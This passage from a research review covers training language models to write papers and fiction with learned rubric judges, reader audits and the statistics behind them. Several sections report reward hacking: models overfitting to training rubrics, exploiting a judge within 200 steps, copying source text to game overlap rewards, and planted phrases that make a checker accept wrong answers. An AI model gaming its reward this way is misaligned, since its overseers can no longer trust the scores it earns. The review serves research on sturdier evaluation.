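The instructions asked for reasons based on quality rather than superficial signs of authorship, and a length limit kept the meta-prompt from growing into another long list. The first test used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for revision and five for checking. On the five checking papers, the authors' sections first scored higher than the model's at the fourth revision. Over the whole process, the authors' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

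One result suggests that the rubric, which was tuned to make people win, did more than detect machine prose. The human authors' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. If the rubric only detected machine prose, there would be no obvious reason for the lead to be larger on better-written papers.

The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After the first round of training, they learned a second set of rubrics that targeted the trained model's remaining weaknesses, and trained again. They kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6, which had not been the training judge, gave these scores, on a scale where the human authors get 10:

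| Writer | Rubrics 1 | Rubrics 2 | Rubrics 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After one round, the model scored higher than the human authors on the rubrics used to train it, but its score fell sharply on the second set of rubrics and did not improve on the third. Anyone checking only the training rubrics would have missed this. The second round reversed the drop on the second set and raised the score on the unseen third set by 1.2 points.

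Meta ranks each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained Qwen first with 9.6 and Claude 5.5 Opus second with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score comes from rubrics on which Qwen had trained. On the third set of rubrics, the two have the same score. Eight of the ten models tested also scored above the human authors on the second set, so rubrics that expose one model's faults may not work as a general measure of expert writing.

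The human check consisted of 38 blind judgments. In 18 of these, the paper's authors compared versions of sections from their own papers, and they preferred the trained Qwen to the untrained one 16 times. The trained model also won 19 of the other 20 judgments, which were of stories. Chance is very unlikely to explain such lopsided results, even with so few judgments. But the team ran the check itself, and both texts in each pair came from a model. The results support the claim that training greatly improved Qwen. They don't show that the new rubrics train a better writer than ordinary ones would, or that the trained model writes as well as people, so the claim that the problem is "solved" goes far beyond the evidence.

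### What carries over to fiction

In the fiction part of Meta's work, the model read a story up to the middle of a scene and had to continue it in the same voice. The originals were public-domain books, and for the rubrics the team favoured less widely read works by writers with credentials such as a Pulitzer or Nobel prize. The team dropped passages that a model could recite from memory. After one round of training, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. The human authors scored 10, and Claude 5 Opus, the best of the other models, scored 6.8.

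This score is less convincing than the one for papers, because the test used the same kind of rubrics as the training. It had no second or third set of rubrics that could reveal the kind of overfitting shown in the table. Still, with 19 wins out of 20, at least some of the gain is probably real. *Aligning Autoresearch* notes that the untrained model followed the original style poorly and often used weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

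Training on the rubric score raised the model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. The team then multiplied the rubric score by a second score, from a program that compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with those of the human original. Training on the combined reward brought the average down to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The rubric score was therefore unaffected by a large change in style that any reader might notice.

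*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also found surface changes in the stories that trained models wrote. Rewarding a model with ordinary rubrics raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while a method that combined comparisons with a gradually changing rubric lowered it to 7.52. Training on the model's own checks of its work put stray non-English fragments into some stories. A program can catch such problems with very little computation and without a judge.

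The lighthouse writer could use the rubric step without training a model. Meta developed its story rubrics from only 52 examples, 20 of which it set aside for checking. The writer would collect a few dozen openings by admired authors, have the model continue each one, and revise the judge's rubric until the judge scores the authors' own continuations higher. The judge needs to be a strong model, because even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B rated a model's stories above the human ones.

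The result depends on the collection, so rubrics learned from old novels could cause the judge to mark down a very modern lighthouse story. The task also differs from inventing a story, because the original opening already supplies the voice, characters and situation.

### Refreshing the judge as the writer changes

Meta's second set of rubrics refreshed the judge with new criteria after the writer had adapted to the old ones. Ye and Benton tested several kinds of refresh on stories. At each refresh, they collected new written comments from Opus on the current stories, updated the small judge and resumed training.

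In one version, they rewrote only the judge's rubric, whenever Opus's grades had clearly fallen. This achieved up to 35% of the possible gain with about 3,000 of Opus's evaluations. Nearly all of that gain came by the first rewrite, and the writer soon scored close to full marks on the later rubrics. Retraining the judge on Opus's comments every 500 or 800 training steps worked much better. It achieved around 80% of the possible gain with 3,000 evaluations at the start and 1,500 more in each round. With 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more in each round, the judge trained the writer as well as Opus itself had.

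The comments mattered more than the scores. A judge trained only on Opus's scores, with as much data as the largest run, was exploited within 200 steps of every refresh. In one of the smaller runs, the judge learned as much from comments alone as from comments with scores. Readers in a story loop should therefore explain what they liked or disliked. For improving the judge's prompt, random stories were as useful as those on which the judge was most uncertain or disagreed most with Opus, so it may be enough to choose stories for readers at random.

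These results come from one or two runs per method, and a model supplied all the expert opinion. Human experts would be slower and less consistent. Just reading 3,000 stories of 1,000 words each would take about 200 hours at 250 words a minute.

Some systems update the rubric automatically. *RARE* (2026) replaces a criterion when all eight responses to a request get full marks on it, since it no longer separates them, and then rescores the same responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a growing list of penalties for newly discovered exploits. The list has to stay short because overlapping entries would penalise one behaviour several times. For example, penalties for "purple prose", "too many similes" and "ornate language" could together lead a loop to avoid all figurative writing. In both systems, models write the new criteria,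 so a weakness that no model detects can survive every update.

### Patches that backfire

Blocking a known exploit can make another one worse. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, rewarding word overlap and similar simple stand-ins for a judge's criteria. The models learned to copy. In a comparison of six matched runs, the copy rate was 0.27 with a cleaning step alone and 0.99 with a format penalty, a common defence against gaming.

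A judge that checks answers only against the documents would rate the copied text as highly faithful. On medical questions with known answers, models trained with the system's own trainer answered 21% correctly, down from 51% before training. The judge also returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% before training, so its average left out many of the answers that most needed checking. A story loop should count how often its judge fails to return a score.

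The penalty may have backfired because it made other shortcuts less rewarding than copying. When *Copying Is Not Grounding* penalised copying itself, the model declined to answer most questions. If a writer penalises similes, the loop may likewise produce more of some other habit that the judge overrates. Lyu and colleagues' method of predicting loopholes before training could help identify that habit.

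Which of a judge's flaws to fix first depends on how widely each can be exploited. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) planted phrases that made a checker accept wrong answers to arithmetic problems. One phrase worked on every problem, while each of the others worked on only one. Blocking the universal phrase removed as many wrong acceptances as blocking all the others, so an audit before training would have rated the two patches equally. After training, the model was right 98.7% of the time with the universal phrase blocked and 90.9% with the others blocked. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's scores were nearly perfect in every case. In fiction, a closing image that raises the judge's score for any story is probably more urgent to fix than a trick that works only in ghost stories.

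*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends multiplying the main reward by the format reward, which is safer than adding the two. Suppose a judge grades a story's quality from 0 to 10, and a program checks its length. If the right length adds 3 points, a story graded 1 can score 4 and beat a story of the wrong length graded 3. If the program instead multiplies the grade by 1 for the right length and 0 for the wrong one, the weak story scores only 1. This stops the model from gaining points for length alone, but the grade still comes from the judge.

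### How many readers an audit needs

Only readers can catch an error that all the judges share. In a simple audit, each reader sees two stories written for the same request, one from the loop and one from a baseline such as best-of-N with an equal budget. Readers don't know which is which, and the order is random. If readers have no preference, the loop's story should win half the time.

To detect a true preference of p, the number of comparisons needed is about

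n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. The reading times below assume 500-word stories and 250 words a minute.

| True preference | Comparisons needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 52 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 13 hours |
| 65% | 85 | 6 hours |
| 70% | 47 | 3 hours |

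Telling 55% from 50% therefore takes nearly 800 comparisons. They should cover many different requests, because 783 opinions on a single pair of lighthouse stories would show only which of those two stories people prefer.

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent. If each reader judges 20 pairs, and two judgments by the same reader have a correlation of 0.05, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,530. For the same total reading time, it is better to have more readers judge fewer pairs each.

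Readers should also be able to call a tie, because an audit then needs fewer comparisons. In an evaluation against its starting model, Writing-R1 won 28% of comparisons, tied 64% and lost 8%. If readers had to choose and did so at random whenever they saw no difference, its win rate would be 60%, and an audit would need 194 comparisons to detect the advantage. With ties set aside, its win rate was 78%, which takes 23 untied comparisons to detect, or about 64 including ties.

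For most writers, 50 comparisons every few generations is a realistic start. A sample that size will usually show a 70% reader preference for one side, but it will detect a 55% preference less than one time in ten. It is large enough to detect a large decline in quality. In Raychev and colleagues' run, the reference judge would have preferred a story from the peak to one from late in the run about 85% of the time. If readers agreed, even 20 comparisons between the two stages would reveal the decline more than nine times in ten.

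Repeated audits need a stricter threshold. With five separate audits at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% even if nothing has changed. Lowering the threshold to 1% keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% preference from 783 to 1,165. Alternatively, the writer can pool sixteen samples of 50 into 800 comparisons, which is enough to detect an average preference of 55% over the whole run, though an early rise and a later fall could go unnoticed in the average.
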